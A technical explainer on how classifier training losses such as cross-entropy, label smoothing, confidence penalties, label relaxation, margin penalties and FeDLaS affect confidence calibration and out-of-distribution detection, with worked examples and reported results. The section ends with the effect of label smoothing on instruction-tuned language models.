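# Training losses for calibrated confidence and out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

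## What a classifier's confidence means and why ordinary training inflates it

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a news story, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and people commonly read that probability as the classifier's confidence, meaning the chance that the prediction is right. A hospital might pass a scan to a doctor whenever confidence falls below some level. A self-driving car might rely on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence that the road is clear. Both arrangements fail if the confidence is wrong, and after ordinary training it is often too high, on inputs the classifier gets wrong and on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

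Engineers can adjust the probabilities after training, or change the loss (the function that training minimises) so that the network learns less extreme probabilities. Many of the alternative losses act on the probabilities of the wrong classes. Understanding what the ordinary loss rewards helps explain why.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

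$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these values, $\max_k p_k$, and its other name is the maximum softmax probability. Each training example carries a label, which picks out the target class $t$; all the others are non-target classes. The usual encoding of the label is "one-hot", a vector $y$ with a 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which also goes by the names log loss and negative log-likelihood:

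$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\log p_t$$

The zeros in the one-hot label delete every term but one. Suppose there are four classes, with the target first, and compare two outputs:

- A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10)
- B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01)

Cross-entropy is $-\log 0.70 = 0.357$ for both A and B, even though A spreads its remaining 0.30 evenly over the other three classes and B puts nearly all of it on one. Non-target entropy measures this difference. It is the entropy of the non-target probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. For A, the rescaled probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the entropy is $\log 3 = 1.099$, the highest possible with three classes. For B, they are roughly (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) and the entropy is 0.291.

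Cross-entropy on a single example does not depend on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, but its average over many examples does. If inputs of a certain kind belong to the second class 28% of the time, that class is the target in 28% of those examples, and a network that outputs A for all of them incurs a higher loss as a result. However, a large network can memorise its training set, and each training image usually has only one label.

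The gradient of the loss fills in the rest of the picture. Write the loss as $L = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_k$ gives $-1$ for the target and 0 for every other class, which is just $-y_k$. Differentiating the second gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

the output minus the one-hot label. For A this is (−0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and for B it is (−0.30, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01). Gradient descent moves against these numbers, so it raises the target logit equally in both cases and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its own probability. The two outputs have the same loss but receive different updates, with B's strong rival taking most of the downward push. Still, moving probability from one wrong class to another while holding the target at 0.70 leaves the loss exactly where it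 was.

The gradient is zero only when the output equals the one-hot label, which softmax cannot produce with finite logits.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right at that confidence. Of a hundred predictions made at 0.8, about eighty should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $\hat P$ its confidence. No finite sample can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual measure sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

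$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For example, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, six with confidence 0.95 and four with confidence 0.75. Five of the six are right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.833 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.117. Two of the four are right, so the gap is 0.25. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.17. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the classifier is overconfident.

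Suppose another classifier makes the same ten predictions, seven of them right, and reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero, and it is perfectly calibrated by definition. Lane (2025) uses this case as an example of perfect calibration in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. But because the confidence never varies, it can't be used to tell the seven correct predictions from the three errors. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, that a forecaster who always quotes the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated and uninformative.

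ECE can also hide miscalibration, because an overconfident group and an underconfident group in the same bin can cancel out, and its value depends on the choice of bins. It also uses only the top probability, so two classifiers with the same top predictions and probabilities get the same ECE, even if one describes the likely alternatives far better. Lane distinguishes this "confidence calibration" from stricter versions that require every class's probability, or the whole probability vector at once, to be calibrated.

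Strictly proper losses avoid the first problem. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy is strictly proper because, if the true probabilities are $q$, its expected value $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ exceeds the entropy of $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is positive unless $p = q$. The Brier score, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, is also strictly proper, since its expected value exceeds the minimum by $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. On a single example, cross-entropy is the same for A and B, but the Brier score is 0.120 for A and 0.169 for B.

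A strictly proper loss splits into calibration and refinement, which reflects how well the model's outputs separate cases with different outcomes. One such loss is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over the ten predictions, the overconfident classifier averages 0.217, of which 0.033 is miscalibration and 0.183 is refinement (the parts are rounded). The constant classifier averages 0.210, all of it refinement, which is slightly better. But relabelling the first classifier's 0.95 as 0.83 and its 0.75 as 0.50 would lower its average to 0.183, well below the constant classifier's. Poor calibration is often easy to repair afterwards, unlike missing information.

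### Using confidence to rank

Many applications need only the ordering of cases by confidence. In selective classification, for example, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. With a threshold of 0.9, the overconfident classifier above answers six cases and gets 83% right, against 70% if it answers all ten. The constant classifier has the same confidence in every case, so it can only answer all ten or none.

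Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to score a ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With correct predictions as positives and errors as negatives, the first classifier reaches 69% and the constant one 50%. Changing the confidences without changing their order does not affect AUROC, so a badly calibrated model can still be good at detecting its own errors.

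The same score can flag an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a source other than the training data and usually belongs to none of the known classes. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so a digit classifier must label a photograph of a dog as a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a simple detector that flags an input when the maximum softmax probability is low. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from scene photographs in another dataset, SUN, was 95%.

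The confidences were too high to be read as probabilities. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on the images it got wrong. The MNIST network averaged 91% on random Gaussian noise, though its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. Detection by confidence is weakest when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, as they often do in practice. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on weblogs, which are close to newspapers in style, and its confidence separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%.

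### Why confidence keeps rising after the network fits its data

Suppose training has reached the point where every training example has its target on top. Multiply all the logits by a number $c > 1$. No prediction changes, but the loss on each example becomes

$$L(c) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq t} e^{-c(z_t - z_k)}\Bigr).$$

Every difference $z_t - z_k$ is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks as $c$ grows, and the loss heads towards zero without reaching it. For an example where some wrong class is on top, at least one term explodes instead, and the loss grows roughly in line with $c$. Applied to output A:

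| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Loss if the first class is the target | Loss if the second class is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.059 | 3.951 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.785 |

Once the classifier gets every training example right, only the third column applies, and larger logits always reduce the loss. The classifier will get some new examples wrong, and the fourth column applies to those, but training does not include them.

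Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear rule separates the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit, because the loss has no finite minimum. The weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges to the separator with the widest margin. Training loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, but validation loss rises logarithmically if the limiting separator misclassifies even one validation example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, where zero-error solutions are finite and the optimiser can reach one.

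The proof covers deep networks only in restricted settings, for example when a single layer is still training. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), training error stayed at 0%, while the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.54 and training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003. Validation error barely moved, from 8.92% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18 because the network assigned less probability to the right answers when it made mistakes.

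*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that after small networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradient aligned with the direction that only scales the logits, with a cosine similarity as high as 0.9 in the output layers. The paper studied delayed generalisation on tiny tasks (modular arithmetic, parity, 200 MNIST digits), so it is evidence for the mechanism but doesn't measure overconfidence in real classifiers. The mechanism explains why weight decay should help. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which counteracts the loss's push to scale up the logits. A loss with a finite target has a similar effect. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot the target, and label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a softer one, so that the optimum is at finite logits.

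### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

A result from image classifiers of the mid-2010s prompted the current literature. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with the 110-layer ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Most of their other combinations of model and dataset, including those for text, had ECEs between 4% and 10%.

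They then varied one factor at a time. ECE rose with depth and width, and was higher with batch normalisation, which standardises activations inside the network to ease training. It fell with more weight decay, and kept falling well after accuracy had stopped improving, so tuning for accuracy alone leaves too little weight decay for good calibration. Guo and colleagues said they had not proved causation, but one of their training curves closely fits the mechanism above. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, the network's probabilities were overfitting, with test cross-entropy getting worse even as test error dropped from 29% to 27%.

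Overfitting is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. Lane cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this family, can be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work in which calibration neither steadily improves nor steadily worsens as parameters are added. Once a network fits its training set, larger logits keep lowering plain cross-entropy, so nothing in the loss stops confidence from rising. How far it rises in a given network depends on regularisation, data and when training ends.

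### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence comes largely from logits that are too big, one remedy is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. After training, engineers freeze the network and choose the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. Because $T$ is positive, scaling preserves the order of the classes for each input and doesn't change accuracy.

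The temperature is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro show that the problem is convex in the inverse temperature $1/T$ and has a unique solution as long as the held-out set contains at least one error. With no errors, the best temperature is zero and confidence goes to 100%, which is the logit-growth problem on a smaller dataset. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard. They also discuss why the held-out fit corrects the miscalibration that training causes, even though both use the same strictly proper loss. The classical answer is that fitting a single parameter can hardly lead to overfitting, while fitting millions can.

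Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own scaling factor, and the fitted factors came out nearly equal, so most of the miscalibration lay in the overall scale. Because temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit, a new loss meant to improve calibration has to beat it, or improve calibration further when combined with it, to justify retraining a network.

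With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which *inputs* rank as more confident, even though it never changes the order of classes within an input. At $T = 2$, the confidence of output A above drops from 0.70 to 0.469, while B's drops only to 0.534. This is because A's remaining probability is spread over three classes that all gain from the flattening, while B's is almost all on one. How probability is divided among the wrong classes made no difference to cross-entropy or ECE, but it now affects the confidence score, and therefore selective classification and OOD detection.

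Some newer networks are underconfident, unlike those studied in 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, recent image models with heavy pretraining and regularisation, on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class benchmark, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The study did not isolate the cause, which could be architecture, pretraining data or the training recipe. Overconfidence persists in other systems. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports it in all the open vision-language models tested on questions about medical images, and larger models did not reduce it, though these models generate answers in text and are not plain classifiers.

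Hekler and colleagues also fitted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet images and then applied it to corrupted ones. At the two most severe levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. One would expect this of an underconfident model, because the fitted temperature raises its confidence and corruption then lowers its accuracy. A temperature is therefore not guaranteed to improve calibration on inputs that look different from the data used to fit it.

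## Label smoothing and entropy penalties

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty act during training, unlike temperature scaling. Both pull the output towards the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$, so they act on the wrong classes as well as the target.

### The smoothed target and its optimum

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing to improve an image classifier. Its argument was that the widely separated logits that one-hot labels encourage make a network slow to adapt, because the gradient on each logit is bounded. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot label with the uniform distribution, using a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

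$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The smoothed label is the average label one would get by replacing the true label, with probability $\alpha$, with a class drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class gets a target probability of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

The gradient on each logit is now $p_k - y_k^{\text{LS}}$, which is zero when the output equals the smoothed target. Softmax can produce that output with finite logits. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e^{z_t - z_k}$, so at the optimum

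$$z_t - z_k = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \ln\Bigl(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Bigr).$$

In the ten-class example, the logit gap is $\ln 91 = 4.51$. If the network overshoots and assigns the target class a probability of 0.97, the gradient on the target logit is +0.06, so gradient descent lowers that logit. With a thousand classes, the gap is 9.11, but the confidence that minimizes the loss is still about 0.90.

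*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the two-class case as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logits. Let $t$ be the target logit minus the other logit, and let the smoothed targets be $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss is then

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-t}) + \varepsilon\log(2+2\cosh t).$$

The first term is cross-entropy, which flattens out as $t$ grows. The second is smallest at $t = 0$ and rises almost linearly in both directions, so once the gap is wide enough, widening it further raises the total.

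Smoothing also gives different losses to outputs A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), which have the same cross-entropy of 0.357 without it. With four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the correct class and 0.025 for each of the others, so the loss is 0.503 for A and 0.592 for B. B's loss is higher because of its two classes at 0.01, which add 0.115 each. For a fixed amount of probability outside the correct class, the loss is lowest when the wrong classes share it equally, even if the input resembles one of them more than the others.

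### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the labels alone and rewarded the entropy of the output:

$$L = -\log p_t - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The gradient of the entropy is $\partial H/\partial z_k = p_k(-\log p_k - H)$. Raising the logit $z_k$ therefore increases the entropy if $-\log p_k$ is above its average, $H$, and decreases it otherwise.

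This loss also has a finite optimum. Setting the full gradient to zero for a wrong class gives $\log p_k = -H - 1/\beta$, which is the same for every wrong class, so the optimum again splits the remaining probability equally among them. Setting the target's gradient to zero as well and subtracting the two conditions gives a gap of $1/(\beta p_t)$ between the target logit and the others. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is about 10 and the confidence is 0.9996, so the penalty barely limits confidence, whereas $\beta = 1$ gives a gap of 2.1 and a confidence of only 0.48.

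Pereyra and colleagues used both of these weights, $\beta = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and $\beta = 1$ on MNIST, because these values performed best on each task. They did not report calibration. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of the test digits correctly, so it would have been badly underconfident if it had been exactly at the optimum.

The gains in task performance were mostly modest. On MNIST, test error fell from 1.28% with dropout to 1.17% with the confidence penalty and 1.23% with label smoothing (each ±0.06 points). In speech recognition on TIMIT, the phoneme error rate fell from 23.2% to 22.0% with the penalty and 21.6% with smoothing. Neither method made much difference to a translation model that already used dropout. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped only when training did not include data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images).

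They also proposed a version that leaves the early stages of training alone and applies the penalty only when entropy drops below a threshold $\Gamma$, by adding $\beta\max(0, \Gamma - H(p))$ to cross-entropy. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward confidence.)

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues later measured calibration with $\beta = 0.1$ in *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) and got mixed results. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 3.73% to 4.00% but lowered a ResNet-101's from 4.97% to 4.68%. On the text dataset 20 Newsgroups, it raised ECE from 22.75% to 22.97%. Small changes are to be expected, because at this weight the optimal confidence can still exceed 0.99.

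### Two directions of divergence from uniform

Both losses can be written as cross-entropy plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence involving the uniform distribution $u$. The divergence is not symmetric, and the two losses use it in opposite directions. Up to constants, label smoothing adds

$$\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k,$$

with weight $\alpha$, and reduces the weight of cross-entropy to $1-\alpha$. The confidence penalty adds $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p)$, with weight $\beta$. The table gives both divergences for A, for B, and for a more extreme version of B.

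| Output | KL(u‖p), label smoothing | KL(p‖u), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.430 | 0.446 |
| B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.324 | 0.688 |
| B with the last two classes cut to 0.000001 | 5.912 | 0.775 |

The divergence in label smoothing goes to infinity as the probability of any class approaches zero. The divergence in the confidence penalty is at most $\log K$, which is 1.386 here, and depends mainly on the probabilities of the most likely classes.

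The gradients differ in the same way. When a network is almost certain, label smoothing still pushes every wrong logit up with a gradient of nearly $\alpha/K$. The entropy term's gradient is proportional to $p_k$ and vanishes as $p_k$ approaches zero, so the penalty has little effect on an output that is already saturated.

Pereyra and colleagues argued that the probabilities of wrong classes are part of what a network has learned. In their example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW might give "Audi" a probability of $10^{-3}$ and "carrot" $10^{-9}$. Under label smoothing, the carrot probability adds more to the loss than any other part of that output. It has almost no effect on the confidence penalty, although the exact optimum under that penalty also gives all wrong classes equal probability.

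### The calibration results of 2019

Label smoothing had been in use for several years when Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that it also improved calibration. They compared ECE on three tasks:

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
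| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error in each case. Temperature scaling removed slightly more each time, though Müller and colleagues said they had not tuned $\alpha$ extensively on ImageNet.

The translation model is also a classifier, because at each step it chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Smoothing improved its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, but worsened its log loss on held-out text. The model trained on one-hot labels had better log loss at every temperature tested. If smoothing had only changed the overall scale of the logits, some temperature should have removed this difference. In the same paper, smoothing also drew the training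 examples of each class into tight clusters in the penultimate features, losing information about how an example resembles other classes.

### Why the smoothed optimum is biased

Cross-entropy is strictly proper with ordinary labels but not with smoothed ones. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. The expected loss is lowest when the output equals the average smoothed target, $(1-\alpha)\pi_k + \alpha/K$. If the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) and $\alpha = 0.1$, the optimum is (0.655, 0.277, 0.034, 0.034). The confidence is 4.5 percentage points too low, and the two unlikely classes each get more than three times their true probability.

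More data would not remove the bias from label smoothing. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) give the example of a linear classifier that minimises squared error on labels of −1 and +1. Smoothing multiplies the ordinary least-squares solution by $1-\alpha$, whatever the size of the dataset.

The shortfall in confidence at the optimum is $\alpha(\pi_{\max} - 1/K)$, where $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely class. It is largest for unambiguous inputs ($\pi_{\max} = 1$), reaching 9 percentage points with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. If a network is exactly at this optimum, subtracting $\alpha/K$ from each probability and dividing by $1-\alpha$ removes the bias.

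Label smoothing biases the loss, but it can improve calibration in practice because a network that has memorised its training set is overconfident on new inputs, and smoothing lowers its confidence. The two errors cancel only if the smoothing strength $\alpha$ matches the amount of overfitting. For example, a ten-class network that gives a confidence of 0.91 to every new input is overconfident by 11 points if its accuracy is 80%, and underconfident by 6 points if its accuracy is 97%. The risk of underconfidence is therefore greatest when smoothing is strong, the network is very accurate, or other regularisation has already lowered its confidence. Smoothing would worsen the calibration of a network like the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident.

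Liu and colleagues varied the smoothing strength $\alpha$ on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-50. ECE fell from 3.73% without smoothing to 3.17% at $\alpha = 0.05$, then rose to 6.53% at 0.1, 12.05% at 0.2 and 18.04% at 0.3. Accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 65.8%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in calibration. The increase in ECE presumably reflects underconfidence, since stronger smoothing lowers confidence but barely changes accuracy.

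Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, split ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, plain cross-entropy had almost no underconfident error. Label smoothing reduced the overconfident part but substantially increased the underconfident part.

### Label relaxation: a set of permitted targets

A smoothed label is less extreme than a one-hot label, but it still gives every class an exact probability. It might assign 91% to one class and 1% to each of nine others, although nobody knows that these probabilities are correct for a particular image. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) identifies this reliance on a single target distribution as the shortcoming of label smoothing and similar methods. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) notes that the true distribution is unlikely to be one-hot either.

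Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed label relaxation in 2021 as a way to avoid choosing. It replaces the target distribution with a set of them, which *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) defines as all distributions that give the labelled class at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the set contains only the one-hot label, and with $\alpha = 1$ it contains every distribution. The loss is the KL divergence to the output from whichever permitted distribution is closest to it. If the output already gives the target $1-\alpha$ or more, the output is itself permitted and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the closest permitted distribution gives the target exactly $1-\alpha$ and divides the rest among the wrong classes in the same proportions as the output does. Those proportions cancel, leaving

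$$L = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{p_t} + \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-p_t}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ this loss is 0.116 for both A and B, so label relaxation does not push the wrong classes towards equal probabilities. It also does not penalise confident outputs: when the target class has probability 0.97, label smoothing with ten classes lowers the target logit, while label relaxation leaves it unchanged.

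However, the bias remains for ambiguous inputs. If inputs belong to the first of two classes 70% of the time and $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected relaxed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.66 in that class, the same as with smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1.

Hanselle and colleagues describe label relaxation as optimistic, because it resolves uncertainty about the target in the model's favour, and they credit it with improving calibration. In their experiments on images and on models that predict human preferences, the preferred method depended on the task, the metric and the validation data.

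*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) builds on the same idea for labels such as "at least 70% probability of cat". It keeps the probability of the best-supported class as a lower bound and leaves the remaining probability unassigned. Several output heads then assign this remainder differently. An optimistic head gives it to the class that head already predicts as most probable. If that is also the best-supported class, the target becomes one-hot again, which restores the incentive that label relaxation removes.

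### Margin-based label smoothing: a penalty beyond a gap

Liu and colleagues looked at label smoothing through the gaps between the largest logit and the others. They showed that $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ never differs by more than $\log K$ from the average gap

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(\max_j z_j - z_k\bigr).$$

Label smoothing is therefore close to a linear penalty on the gaps. A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere, so it keeps pushing towards equal logits even when the gaps are already small, at which point the network would be giving up useful information. Their alternative tolerates any gap up to a margin $m$:

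$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

They fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and chose $m$ on validation data, which gave 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. At those settings the penalty outweighs cross-entropy as soon as a gap passes the margin, so the optimum for a correctly classified training example has every gap equal to $m$. That gives a confidence of 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and 0.991 on Tiny-ImageNet, while label smoothing at the strength they used, 0.05, gives about 0.95. The margin therefore allows more confidence on clear examples but still stops the logits from growing indefinitely.

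The ResNet-50's ECE on Tiny-ImageNet was 1.64% with the margin and 3.17% with label smoothing. On 20 Newsgroups, ECE was 5.40% with the margin and 8.07% with label smoothing, and on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, it was 2.78% and 5.16%. For image segmentation, where the network classifies every pixel, a ResNet-50 model's ECE was 8.26% with plain cross-entropy, 9.35% with label smoothing and 7.94% with the margin.

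The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Liu and colleagues tuned the margin on validation sets but took the smoothing strength from earlier papers. With a poorly chosen margin of 20, ECE on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.99%, little better than label smoothing. Bahavan and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on the bird images with the same type of network, a ResNet-101. ECE was 3.51% with label smoothing and 5.62% with the margin. They trained each network only once and used half the penalty weight, so the reversal may reflect sensitivity to settings more than which method is better.

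### FeDLaS: a different strength for each example

Both label smoothing and the margin apply one setting to every example, and both can only restrain confidence. Bahavan and colleagues designed FeDLaS (Feature-Modulated Bidirectional Label Smoothing) to vary the strength by example, so that smoothing can also weaken where the network is underconfident. For example $i$, the strength is

$$\alpha_i = 2\alpha\,S(\beta\,g_i\,n_i), \qquad n_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert_1 - \mu}{\sigma},$$

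where $S$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The quantity $\lVert h_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the example's penultimate features, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of its mean and standard deviation. The constant $\beta$ sets the sensitivity (it has nothing to do with the weight of the confidence penalty), and $g_i$ is either +1 or −1.

Bahavan and colleagues measure confidence by the norm $\lVert h_i\rVert_1$ because softmax probabilities bunch up near 1 during training, whereas the norm still varies between easy and hard examples. A small network, the gate, takes the logits as input and sets $g_i$. When $g_i$ is +1, examples with large norms get more smoothing, and when it is −1 they get less. With a base strength of 0.05 and $\beta = 4$, the value Bahavan and colleagues used with label smoothing, an example one standard deviation above the average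 norm gets a strength of 0.098 when $g_i$ is +1 and 0.002 when it is −1. The gate is trained along with the classifier and without a validation set, so its training doesn't directly measure calibration on new inputs.

FeDLaS can be added to either label smoothing or the margin penalty. The ECEs on standard benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Smoothing + FeDLaS | Margin | Margin + FeDLaS |
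|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 1.63 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.56 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.68 | 3.59 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94 | 3.06 | 6.08 | 7.48 | 6.10 | 4.51 |

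FeDLaS improved the margin penalty in all six settings, though often only slightly, and made label smoothing worse in two of them. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling of an ordinary network beat every variant. On CIFAR-10, the large advantage over temperature scaling depends partly on the measure used. With bins that each hold the same number of predictions, the margin penalty with FeDLaS had calibration errors of 3.20% and 3.58% on the two networks, compared with 3.67% and 3.62% for temperature scaling.

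FeDLaS had its most impressive result on aircraft photographs, where a vision transformer trained with it had an ECE of 12.38%, compared with 20.53% for label smoothing, though again in a single run. FeDLaS also recovered some of the OOD detection ability that the CIFAR networks had lost under static smoothing.

### Label smoothing in language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests, using examples of instructions and good responses. At each position in a response, the model is a classifier over its vocabulary, which may contain 256,000 tokens. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of that size, the optimal logit gap is 14.65, compared with 4.51 for ten classes.

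Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident and that smoothing largely prevented it. They tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing of 0.1, and tested each on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons, and accuracy rarely changed by more than a point. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, LLaMA3-8B's ECE fell from 5.0% to 1.2% after tuning on one dataset, and Gemma2-2B's from 34.1% to 2.0%. (Two of the 27 entries, for different models, match in every figure, so one is probably a copying error.)

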